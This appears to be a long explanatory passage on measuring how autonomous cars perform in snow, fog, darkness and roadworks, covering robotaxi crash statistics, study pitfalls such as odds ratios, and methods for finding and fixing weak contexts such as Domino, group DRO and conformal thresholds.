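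The trend remained in both datasets after falling snow was filtered out of the test frames. Filtering should have removed the trend if the snow itself had helped. Filtering also raised the Michigan scores, so falling snow did some harm there, and something else that increased with the snow more than offset that harm.

The improvement came almost entirely from fewer missed cars, so Yang and Bos looked at which properties best predicted whether a detector would find a car. The number of lidar points on the car mattered most in both datasets, followed by the car's distance in the Michigan data and the brightness of its reflections in the Canadian data. The amount of snowfall added almost nothing to the prediction. But the average number of points per car rose with snowfall, with a correlation of 0.82 across the Michigan groups and 0.73 across the Canadian ones. The Michigan cars were not significantly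 closer in heavy snow, so distance doesn't explain the extra points.

Snow on cars probably makes them easier for lidar to detect. A coating of snow makes a car bigger. It also gives the car a matt surface that sends some of the laser light back, whereas glossy paint can reflect a slanting pulse away. Yang and Bos found both effects in a separate controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles. They also suggest that snow may smooth out a cluttered background and that the lidar may register flakes close to a car as part of it.

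The correlations rest on only about ten Michigan groups and fifteen Canadian ones, judging from the reported significance levels. The data for the heaviest snow may also come from a few drives past different cars. Filtering can't restore points that the snow blocked, so the comparison understates the harm falling snow does. The study also covers only cars, but Yang and Bos plan to test whether a coating helps with smaller objects such as pedestrians, where a weaker signal may matter more.

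Yang and Bos call the number of points a confounding factor, meaning something that varies with snowfall and affects detection but isn't caused by the snowfall. If the coating produces the extra points, that label doesn't quite fit, because snowfall causes the coating. Whether to adjust for the number of points depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know how many cars a lidar will miss on those Michigan streets in heavy snow should use the unadjusted result. But that result is too optimistic for a clean car that has just left a garage, because the car has no coating and the lidar still has to detect it through the falling snow.

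A better experiment would separate the two effects by scanning the same parked cars with and without a coating of snow, both when snow is falling and when it isn't. A company that can't do this should at least record snow on vehicles separately from snow in the air.

### What a published table should contain

The next table has invented figures for one version of a robotaxi company's software over six months. Any entry into a closed lane counts as a failure unless a worker or police officer directed it.

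| Context | Closures passed (sites) | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval | Human rate at the same sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 12,000 (900) | 6 | 0.05% | 0.02–0.11% | 0.04% |
| Dry, night | 3,000 (310) | 6 | 0.20% | 0.07–0.43% | 0.06% |
| Rain above 2.5 mm per hour | 800 (140) | 0 | 0% | below 0.37% | 0.08% |
| Snow on the road, none falling | 60 (11) | 2 | 3.3% | 0.4–11.5% | 0.3% |
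| Heavy snowfall | 0 | – | not tested | – | – |
| Everything else | 140 (35) | 1 | 0.7% | 0.02–3.9% | 0.1% |
| All closures | 16,000 (1,396) | 15 | 0.09% | 0.05–0.15% | 0.05% |

The car had no failures in the rain, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be more than four times the human rate. On snowy roads, 60 closures are enough to suggest that the car does worse than people, because even the lower end of the interval is above the human rate. That conclusion would be weaker if both failures happened at the same site, so the table should also give the number of sites. The human rates need intervals too, unless the company observed so many drivers that the uncertainty is negligible.

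Heavy snowfall belongs in the table even though the company has no results for it, because readers might otherwise assume the snow row covers it. The row for everything else makes the failures across contexts add up to the total, so readers can check that none are missing.

The company should also publish the exact boundaries of each context, when it set them, the software version and dates, and who decided what counted as a failure. Results from test tracks and simulators should go in separate tables, because adding a million simulated closures to 60 real ones would make the failure rate on snowy roads look close to zero.

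## What road records show when they are split by context

Waymo publishes more about its safety record than any other robotaxi company. Its overall results are good, but it splits them by city and type of crash rather than by weather, light or roadworks. Federal crash reports record some of those conditions, but not how many miles the cars drove in them.

### Two comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that set off an airbag were 82 per cent less frequent, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent. The last figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so chance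 can't explain the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied an earlier period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that, until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report much more minor crashes than human drivers do. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which made up 22 per cent of the 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the comparison with human drivers uses its 64 driverless crashes.

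| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Outcome | crashes with any reported injury | crashes a person would report to the police |
| Human benchmark | police-reported injury crashes in the same counties, adjusted for location and under-reporting | police-reported crashes in the same areas and years |
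| Difference from human drivers | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The IIHS result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

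Both comparisons take their Waymo crashes from the company's own reports, but IIHS chose its method independently and reached a similar conclusion. The injury comparisons may favour robotaxis because they often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in the federal crash reports had no passengers. Among crashes serious enough to compare, a smaller share of the driverless ones caused an injury, and empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes fell about as much as its injury crashes. That is a good answer, but empty cars probably still make the injury figure look somewhat better than it would if every car carried someone.

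### Adjusting the benchmark for place

Robotaxis drive where people want rides, which is often in busy districts where human drivers crash more too. Waymo therefore recalculates the human crash rate for the places where its own cars drive:

adjusted human rate = Σ w(g) · h(g)

Here w(g) is the share of Waymo's miles driven in a small map area g, and h(g) is the human crash rate there. This is the same weighted average as the aggregate failure rate, but it weights human crash rates by Waymo's share of miles in each area.

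Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in a city centre and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet drives 70 per cent of its miles in the centre, it should be compared with the 4.8 crashes per million miles that human drivers would have with the same mix of driving. A fleet that crashes 3 times per million miles is therefore slightly above the human average, but more than a third below the human rate for the same mix.

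The adjustment can also make a company's record look worse. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a robotaxi fleet in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch it moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30 per cent above the county's. All five authors work for Waymo, but the reasoning applies to any fleet.

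Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that police never hear about, which NHTSA estimates make up 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human one.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have not yet driven enough on motorways. It therefore excludes the motorway roadworks that led to the company's June 2026 recall, and would have excluded any crashes there.

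Waymo does not adjust directly for weather. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, so both groups have the same climate but not necessarily the same driving conditions. If Waymo kept its cars off the road during a storm, the human crash rate would still include crashes in that storm. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages, and it describes no adjustment for roadworks. IIHS's summary describes matching by area and year but doesn't mention weather or roadworks.

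*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that comparing crashes per mile is not enough if the two sides drove in different conditions. Here the reductions are so large that differences in weather are unlikely to reverse the overall result. But the result could easily be reversed in one uncommon kind of weather, because crashes in those conditions would hardly change the total.

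### Crashes at dawn and dusk

An older study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), looked at light and weather. It reported an odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.98 for turning. The data don't show that automated cars have accidents more often than human drivers in these conditions, although the abstract says their accidents "occur more frequently" and a press summary, Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, similarly describes the cars as more prone to accidents at those times.

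In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. If more of the patients smoked, smoking may be a cause. Abdel-Aty and Ding used the same statistical method to compare crashes of automated cars with crashes of human-driven cars. They matched each of 548 automated-car crashes in California with five human-driven crashes at the same place or on a similar road nearby, and controlled for the day of the week and time of day. They then calculated which features were more common in the automated cars' crashes.

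The study includes no trips that ended safely, so it can't show how often either kind of car crashes. Leaving aside the matching, the odds ratio for dawn or dusk is

odds ratio = (a₁m₁ / a₂m₂) / (h₁n₁ / h₂n₂)

where a and h are the crash rates per mile of automated and human-driven cars, m and n are the miles they drive, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for dawn or dusk and all other times. Suppose both kinds of car drive the same share of their miles at dawn and dusk. If human drivers crash 10 times per million miles at any hour, and automated cars crash 5.25 times at dawn and dusk and once at other times, the odds ratio is 5.25. Yet the automated car crashes about half as often as human drivers at dawn and dusk. The odds ratio would also be 5.25 if automated cars were no worse at dawn and dusk than at other times but did much more of their driving then.

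Waymo's figures show that a type of crash can have a high odds ratio even when its rate is lower than for human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169 out of about 1,024 over the same distance. Their odds ratio is about 4.7, almost as high as the one for dawn and dusk, but Waymo's cars had 48 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had. Front-to-rear collisions make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes only because the reduction in other kinds was even greater.

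Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that they couldn't compare crash rates directly, because automated cars had driven so much less than human drivers. Their finding could still mean that dawn and dusk are relatively difficult for automated cars, which would be plausible because low sun interferes with cameras. But the evidence is thin, since only about 14 of the 548 crashes (2.55 per cent) happened at dawn or dusk, according to the supplement. The share was higher, at 4.89 per cent, among all the human crashes they collected.

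Matching can reverse a difference like this, but the reversal here is large. For the odds ratio to reach 5.25, only about 0.5 per cent of the matched human crashes could have happened at dawn or dusk, unless adjustments for other features explain the difference. Controlling for time of day may also have removed much of the contrast between daylight and dusk that the study was meant to measure. The turning result has a similar weakness, because turning made up nearly the same share of the automated cars' crashes (10.8 per cent) as of all human drivers' crashes (10.5 per cent).

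The study also found an odds ratio of 0.335 for rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that radar and other sensors help automated cars in the rain. But the ratio would also be low if the companies had tested less in the rain.

Newer data suggest that driverless cars are not especially bad at turning. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. Jang cautions that the two studies are not directly comparable. Waymo's crash rates are better evidence. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, though not all of these involved turning. Waymo publishes no equivalent comparison for dawn and dusk.

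### What public crash reports contain

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. The reports cover injuries, airbags, towing, lighting and what the vehicles were doing beforehand, and include the company's written account. They don't record mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles but other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate how often the other companies' cars crash.

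Companies can ask NHTSA to keep some fields in their crash reports confidential, including the written account, the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. These fields would be especially useful for finding contexts where a system performs poorly. Without the software version, for example, a researcher can't tell whether crashes at roadworks stopped after an update. Waymo's comparison also combines all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group.

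Records also differ in what they count as a crash. In the California figures that Abdel-Aty and Ding collected, automated cars had 150 crashes in about 6 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million. Human drivers had about 0.53 per million in 2019 (the supplement's table gives 0.05, which is ten times too low for the counts beside it). The human figure includes only crashes that injured or killed someone, while companies had to report automated-car crashes that caused any damage, so the almost 50-fold difference doesn't show that automated cars crash more often. About 41 per cent of the collisions in Waymo's federal reports changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

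Small coding choices can even reverse the direction of a result. Jang found 791 federal reports in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted any towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, reversing collisions seemed about ten times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing collisions remained.

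The written accounts often omit relevant facts. Jang used a language model to judge from these accounts whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police. Of 112 crashes in which another field recorded an airbag deployment, the model rejected 20 because the account never mentioned the airbag. The accounts may also favour the company. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the text in only 7. Searching the accounts for "snow" or "cones" would probably miss crashes for the same reason.

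### Estimating risk without mileage

Researchers sometimes use one kind of crash as a substitute for mileage, a method called induced exposure. It assumes that the more a car drives, the more often other drivers rear-end it. Jang found that driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle in about 12 serious crashes for every 100 in which another vehicle rear-ended them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

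Scanlon and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for automated cars because the software's driving style may affect how often other drivers hit them. Teoh and colleagues' figures support this objection, since other vehicles hit Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. But the resulting error seems small here. If Waymo's cars struck others at 9 per cent of the human rate and were struck at 60 per cent of the human rate, dividing the first figure by the second would give a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's 0.12.

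In principle, researchers could calculate this ratio separately for rain, darkness or dusk without knowing the mileage in each. A higher ratio in the rain would suggest the car had more trouble avoiding vehicles ahead. But Jang's data included only 167 serious driverless crashes of all kinds, far too few to split this way. The method also can't reveal failures that don't involve another vehicle, such as driving into an empty closed lane.

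### The school-bus recall

Some repeated errors don't appear in crash records. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could pass school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, including some after Waymo had updated its software.

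Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes, so it leaves out illegal passes that hit nobody. By June 2026, its cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 68 over the same distance. If each of the 19 illegal passes there had injured a child, Waymo's total would have been about 30, still 56 per cent below the human figure.

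Waymo's cars had a good overall record in Austin and probably prevented many injuries there, but they also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, which could have killed a child. A parent deciding whether a child can safely cross in front of a bus needs to know how often the cars fail to stop for one.

The 19 illegal passes don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The cars failed almost one time in ten if they encountered 200 buses, but only about one time in a thousand if they encountered 20,000. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, so a fair comparison would need their rate too. Cameras on the buses could measure both rates at the same stops.

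### What the records show about snow

Waymo says that none of its cities has appreciable snowfall, so snow is missing from both the robotaxi data and the human benchmark. Its 271 million miles therefore provide no direct evidence of how its cars would compare with human drivers in snow. The IIHS study provides none either, because it covers four of the same cities.

Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement lists snow, slush or ice on the road in 3.2 per cent of the 548 automated-car crashes, or about 18, compared with 1.1 per cent of the human ones. The automated-car share is surprisingly high for California, and the supplement doesn't explain it. Without figures for miles driven on snowy roads, it is unclear whether the automated cars did badly there, they drove there more than people did, or the road surface was miscoded.

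A large fleet in a snowy city might collect the missing mileage in a winter or two, since Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At the average human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would need about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. The human crash rate in the same snow would be harder to measure. Police reports record the crashes, but yearly mileage figures don't separate out the miles driven while it was snowing, so road agencies would have to match daily traffic counts to the weather.

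## Finding weak contexts and improving them

A table of failure rates covers only the contexts someone thought to list. If snow-covered temporary signs aren't listed, failures to detect them are hidden in a broader category such as "snow" or "everything else". Engineers can look for missing contexts by examining their software's past errors and by creating difficult scenes on purpose.

### Grouping errors without context labels

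Suppose a company has 20,000 labelled pictures of stop signs and its software missed 900 of them. Searching the 900 for patterns by hand is slow, and people tend to find the patterns they expect. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes a program that does the search automatically. It was designed for classifiers, which label a whole image, so the company would first crop out each labelled sign with some of its surroundings.

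Domino first uses a model such as CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures, so a picture of a snowy sign and the phrase "a sign covered in snow" get similar embeddings.

The program then sorts the pictures into groups. It assumes that each group j has a typical embedding z, a typical true label y and a typical model output ŷ, and scores how well a picture fits the group by

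P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

The program adds up each picture's scores across the groups and adjusts the groups until they fit the pictures as a whole as well as possible. The exponent γ sets how much the errors count compared with the content. If γ is zero, the program groups pictures that look alike, whether or not the software got them right. If γ is very large, the program puts all the misses together, whatever they look like. A moderate value can give a group of similar-looking signs that the software mostly missed.

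To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase with the closest embedding from a list of thousands. If the group is mostly stop signs in snow, the subtraction removes what all stop signs have in common, so the phrase describes the snow.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model with a known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases the weak group was rare in the training data; in others it lacked a misleading cue or had many wrong labels. Domino found the weak group in 36 per cent of the cases, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. For photographs, its first choice of phrase to describe the group was correct in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of weakness.

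A much simpler method, sorting cases by true label and model output, did better where the model had relied on a misleading cue. This sorting puts misses and false alarms in separate groups. The result makes sense because a network that uses a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung will mostly miss patients without drains and raise false alarms for healthy lungs with drains. Engineers can do this in a few minutes, so it's worth trying first.

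### How often the groups are real

To count spurious groups, a tester has to know all of a model's weaknesses. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect whether artificial pictures of simple shapes contained a square. They mislabelled certain kinds of training picture so that each network had between one and three known blind spots. They also tried to create blind spots in networks trained on real photographs, such as a failure to recognise zebras as animals.

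| Method | Blind spots found, artificial pictures | Spurious groups, artificial pictures | Blind spots found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot is Plumb and colleagues' own method. All four methods found fewer blind spots in real photographs, even though that test was more lenient. Nobody could count the spurious groups in the photographs, because those networks probably had other unknown weaknesses.

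The 7 per cent for Domino is also too optimistic for someone who reads every group it returns. Each method could return ten groups, but Plumb and colleagues checked only enough of them to cover the blind spots that the method found. They also left out the networks in which a method found no blind spots.

All the methods did worse when a network had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse when a blind spot was more specific. This matters for driving, where a weak context may be as specific as temporary signs in snow at night.

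Even a real group can give a misleading failure rate, because the search program looks for errors. Suppose the perception software misses 100 of 1,000 signs that are lightly dusted with snow. The search program may return only those 100 and describe them as "signs in snow", which makes a 10 per cent miss rate look like 100 per cent. The remedy is to treat the description as a hypothesis and measure the miss rate on new pictures that fit it. If the software missed the sign in 10 of 100 new pictures, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate would be about 5 to 18 per cent.

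Bissoto and colleagues used a version of Domino that doesn't need the true labels to form its groups. To test it, they added two kinds of artificial mark to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and treated only the lines as known. Comparing X-rays with and without lines missed the larger accuracy gap caused by the tags, but the program found groups with a matching gap. A carmaker could sort unlabelled pictures from its fleet in the same way, though it would still need labels to measure each group's error rate.

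### Searching a simulator

Grouping can only reveal weaknesses that are already in the data. A simulator lets engineers look for others by varying conditions such as the fog, the height of the sun and the position of a parked lorry. When there are too many conditions to test every combination, the software tries a few, scores the results and then tries combinations similar to those that scored worst.

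The search needs a score that changes gradually. In the stop-sign test by Vassilev and colleagues, the score could be how far before the last safe braking point the car recognises the sign. If thicker fog cuts this margin from 20 metres to 12 and then to 5, the search can keep thickening the fog until the margin is negative. If each run were scored only as a pass or a failure, all three would be passes, and the scores would not show that thicker fog was bringing the car closer to failure.

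A search finds failures much faster than random testing, but its failure rate has no direct meaning. Imagine that half of 1,000 simulated approaches have a partly hidden sign, and that the car fails in 200 of those and in 1 of the other 500. It has failed in 20 per cent of the runs. If only one sign in 1,000 on real roads is partly hidden, the rate on an ordinary mix of signs is

0.001 × (200/500) + 0.999 × (1/500) ≈ 0.0024

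or about 0.24 per cent. The reweighting depends on knowing how common hidden signs are, which the simulator can't supply.

Some of the failures the search finds may come from the simulator rather than the car. A fog model that draws bright edges around distant objects, for example, could produce hundreds of failures that never happen on a road. Engineers therefore need to reproduce the worst cases on a test track, at least roughly, before they spend months fixing them.

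### Artificial fog and real fog

A cheaper test artificially degrades real pictures. Software can blur a picture, add noise, or, given the distance to the scene at each pixel, add fog using Koschmieder's formula. The test compares the same picture with and without fog, so the fog must have caused any difference in the system's results. When the pictures were taken in different real weather, other changes in the scene could have caused the difference.

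But real fog comes in patches, scatters headlights and leaves water on the lens, and most artificial fog does none of this. Gains on artificial fog may therefore not carry over to real fog. DA-Detect, a 2023 method for adapting a detector to fog without labelled foggy pictures, raised the score on artificial fog from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 its developers gave as the best achievable. On the real fog in DAWN, Taylor and colleagues measured 20.4 for DA-Detect and 21.4 for what was apparently the detector without it.

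This result comes from one method tested on a few hundred pictures, and DAWN's cameras and streets also differ from those DA-Detect was trained on. The lidar simulations of snow went wrong in a similar way, though, because they left out the snow on the cars. However, the camera monitor that Aher trained on artificial damage recognised real fog, rain and snow fairly well. Artificial weather can reveal that a detector is sensitive to low contrast, but the size of the drop in performance is poor evidence of how often the detector will fail in real fog.

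### Encounters of kinds not yet seen

Fleets also keep logs of unusual encounters, such as a sofa on the motorway or a worker holding a stop sign. Such a log can be used to estimate how many kinds of encounter are still missing from it. Let N be the number of encounters in the log and n₁ the number of types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

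n₁/N

If a log of 10,000 encounters has 400 types that occur only once, about 4 per cent of the next encounters will be of new types. This is because each of those 400 encounters, 4 per cent of the log, would have been new to a log made of the other 9,999. The next encounter is compared with a log only one encounter longer, so its chance of being new is about the same.

If a car has an unusual encounter every 500 miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will have 2,000 a week, and about 80 will be of types it has never logged. A company can't prepare for each of the 80 individually, but it can test how its cars respond to something new.

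The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the types. If they count a red sofa and a blue sofa separately, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. If thirty cars pass the same carnival float on one afternoon, the float will look like a common type and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also applies only to the mix of driving in the log, and a new city would bring more new types.

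The most serious gap is in the log, because a car that fails to detect something and drives past without incident may record nothing unusual. Good–Turing estimates how many new kinds of encounter the fleet will record, so it is most likely to leave out the kinds that the software is worst at detecting.

### Training for the worst group

Once engineers know which groups are weak, they can change what training rewards. Ordinary training neglects rare groups because they hardly affect the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

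min over θ of max over g of E[loss | g]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and E[loss | g] is the average loss in group g. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, gives each group a weight q(g), and the weights add up to 1. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group and makes two updates:

1. q(g) ← q(g) · exp(η · loss), after which it rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
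2. θ ← θ − ε · q(g) · (gradient of the loss)

The constants η and ε set the step sizes. The first update raises the weight of groups with a high loss, and the second adjusts the network most strongly for groups with a high weight.

Suppose clean signs have a loss of 0.05, partly hidden signs have a loss of 2, and the two groups start with equal weights. With η = 0.1, one update for each group moves the weights to 45 per cent for the clean signs and 55 per cent for the hidden ones. If the losses stayed the same, the hidden signs would have 88 per cent of the weight after ten updates for each group. In practice, their loss falls as the network improves on them, so their weight grows more slowly.

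A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, for hair colour in CelebA, and for MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. The middle column gives results for a simpler method that samples every group equally often throughout training.

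| Test | Ordinary training (average / worst) | Equal draws (average / worst) | Group DRO (average / worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised the average error from 3.0 to 6.5 per cent, so the network made more than twice as many mistakes on the ordinary mix of pictures, though Sagawa and colleagues describe the loss in average accuracy as small. If water birds on land are the worst group and everything else counts as a single group, group DRO would make fewer mistakes overall only if water birds on land made up more than about 12 per cent of the pictures. They make up 1.2 per cent of the training set. A carmaker facing the same trade-off could still prefer group DRO if errors in the rare group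 did much more harm, or if it planned to move the cars somewhere the group was common.

With the usual settings, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with both. The network had learned its training pictures almost perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the training pictures so closely, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. This raised worst-group accuracy with group DRO to between 87 and 88 per cent, while ordinary training with the same limits stayed below 40.

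Accuracy on small groups also tends to be lower on new pictures than on training pictures. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the correction adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.04 to that of a group of 3,000. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent.

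An inherently hard group also makes the network do worse on groups it could have improved. If packed snow hides the lettering on a sign, for example, the loss stays high however long the network trains, and the group's weight keeps growing. Engineers should keep such cases out of the groups, or subtract the part of the loss that no model could avoid.

The method also requires a group label for each training picture. Carmakers can get much of this information from time, location and weather records. Hospitals often can't, so Li and colleagues estimated the groups from the images and used those estimates in five methods for improving weak groups. Across retinal photographs, images of skin lesions and chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by between 1 and 18 points in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy averaged over the classes fell in four of the 15. For skin lesions, the best worst-group accuracy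 was still only 49.4 per cent.

### More data, artificial weather or better use of sensors

Collecting targeted data works best for objects that are clearly visible but rare in training. Training on pictures of roadworks, for example, raised detection scores on ROADWork by more than 25 points. Finding and labelling the pictures takes the most effort. Engineers can use the embeddings from Domino to search an unlabelled archive for pictures close to a phrase such as "stop sign beside cones". After training on the new pictures, they need to retest all the other contexts, because Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse.

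Adding artificial weather to existing pictures takes less work, because the labels from the clear pictures still apply. Taylor and colleagues' review includes two older results on real fog. In one, training with artificial fog raised the average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, on just 33 pictures. In the other, it seems to have raised the overall score only from 28.8 to 30.8, while a network that also learned to adjust the picture before detection reached 37.1. Together with the DA-Detect result, these results suggest that the gain from artificial fog alone is small and unreliable.

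Weighting sensors by reliability can help when the camera image is damaged but another sensor still works. Park and colleagues use a small network to estimate the reliability R of each part of the camera image, from 0 to 1. The software multiplies each part's features by 0.2 + 0.8R, so a completely unreliable part keeps a fifth of its strength. To train the network, they labelled whole recordings as clear or blocked and compared what the camera showed with what the lidar and radar measured at the same point.

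The next table shows results for their better detector on K-Radar. The scores are average precision for locating cars from above.

| Weather | Lidar and radar | With camera, unweighted | With camera, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.8 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Overcast | 88.6 | 83.5 | 88.2 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 59.3 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Light snow | 80.9 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
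| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
| All | 77.5 | 78.6 | 82.0 |

The weighted version outperformed the plain camera version in every kind of weather. Without direct training on reliability, the network had to learn the weights from detection errors alone, and the overall score fell to 76.4, below the score without a camera. Adding the camera and weighting slowed the detector from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second.

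In recordings where weather blocked the whole camera image, weighting only brought the score back to what it was without a camera, because the most it can do with a useless image is ignore it. Park and colleagues have not yet applied the method to lidar or radar, which snow can also degrade.

The sizes of these gains can't be compared directly, because they come from different tests. A better way to choose a fix is to look at the failures. If a person can easily recognise the missed object in the camera image, more training examples or worst-group training should help. If the person can't recognise it but the radar data shows a clear return, the software needs to use the radar better. If the detector found the object but gave it a low score, the threshold may be too high.

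### A separate threshold for each weather condition

Changing the threshold is the easiest remedy because the network stays the same. In a November 2026 study, Taylor and colleagues used conformal risk control to choose a separate threshold for each weather condition.

They first set a limit α on the average share of objects missed per image, in this case 20 per cent. They then ran the detector on n labelled images from one weather condition and calculated R(τ), the average share it missed at threshold τ. The method picks the highest threshold for which

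(n · R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The 1 in the numerator stands for the next image, in which the detector might miss everything. If that image is like a random draw from the same collection as the others, the expected share of objects missed in it is at most α. The fewer the images, the stricter the extra 1 makes the rule. DAWN has 256 usable fog images, and Taylor and colleagues used half of them at a time, so the detector could miss at most 19.4 per cent in those 128. With nine images the limit would be 11 per cent, and with fewer than four no threshold would qualify.

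With a separate threshold for each weather condition, every condition in DAWN stayed within the limit on held-out test images. With a single threshold for all of DAWN, fog exceeded the limit in 98 per cent of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds raised recall in fog from about 75 to 81 per cent, and at night on BDD100K from between 64 and 72 per cent to about 80. These gains came with up to 6.2 false detections per image in DAWN and up to 117 per image at night on BDD100K.

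The 20 per cent limit is an average over images, so the detector may find every object in four images and miss every object in the fifth. An image with one missed pedestrian also counts as much as one with twenty missed cars. A car may well drive into thicker fog than the images show, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Even in similar fog, the misses will tend to cluster, because fog lasts for many frames.

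Taylor and colleagues also compared separate thresholds with a single one by total errors, counting each miss as λ false detections. The total with separate thresholds was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with a single one, so by this measure they brought essentially no benefit. Separate thresholds hold the miss rate at a chosen level only by producing more false detections.

To improve on this, Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the probability that each box is real from its size, its position and the detector's internal outputs. They fitted the model without DAWN, and its estimates were too low on DAWN's fog images. Among boxes with an estimated probability of about 9 per cent, 17 per cent were real. The final tests, including a version with a guaranteed miss rate, are still to come.

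### Objects that leave no signal

Even when Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score above 0.001, the detector still missed 11 to 18 per cent of the objects, so no threshold can meet a miss-rate limit below that. If the miss rate for fog is in this range, about half or more of the objects that the single threshold missed in fog could not have been found at any threshold.

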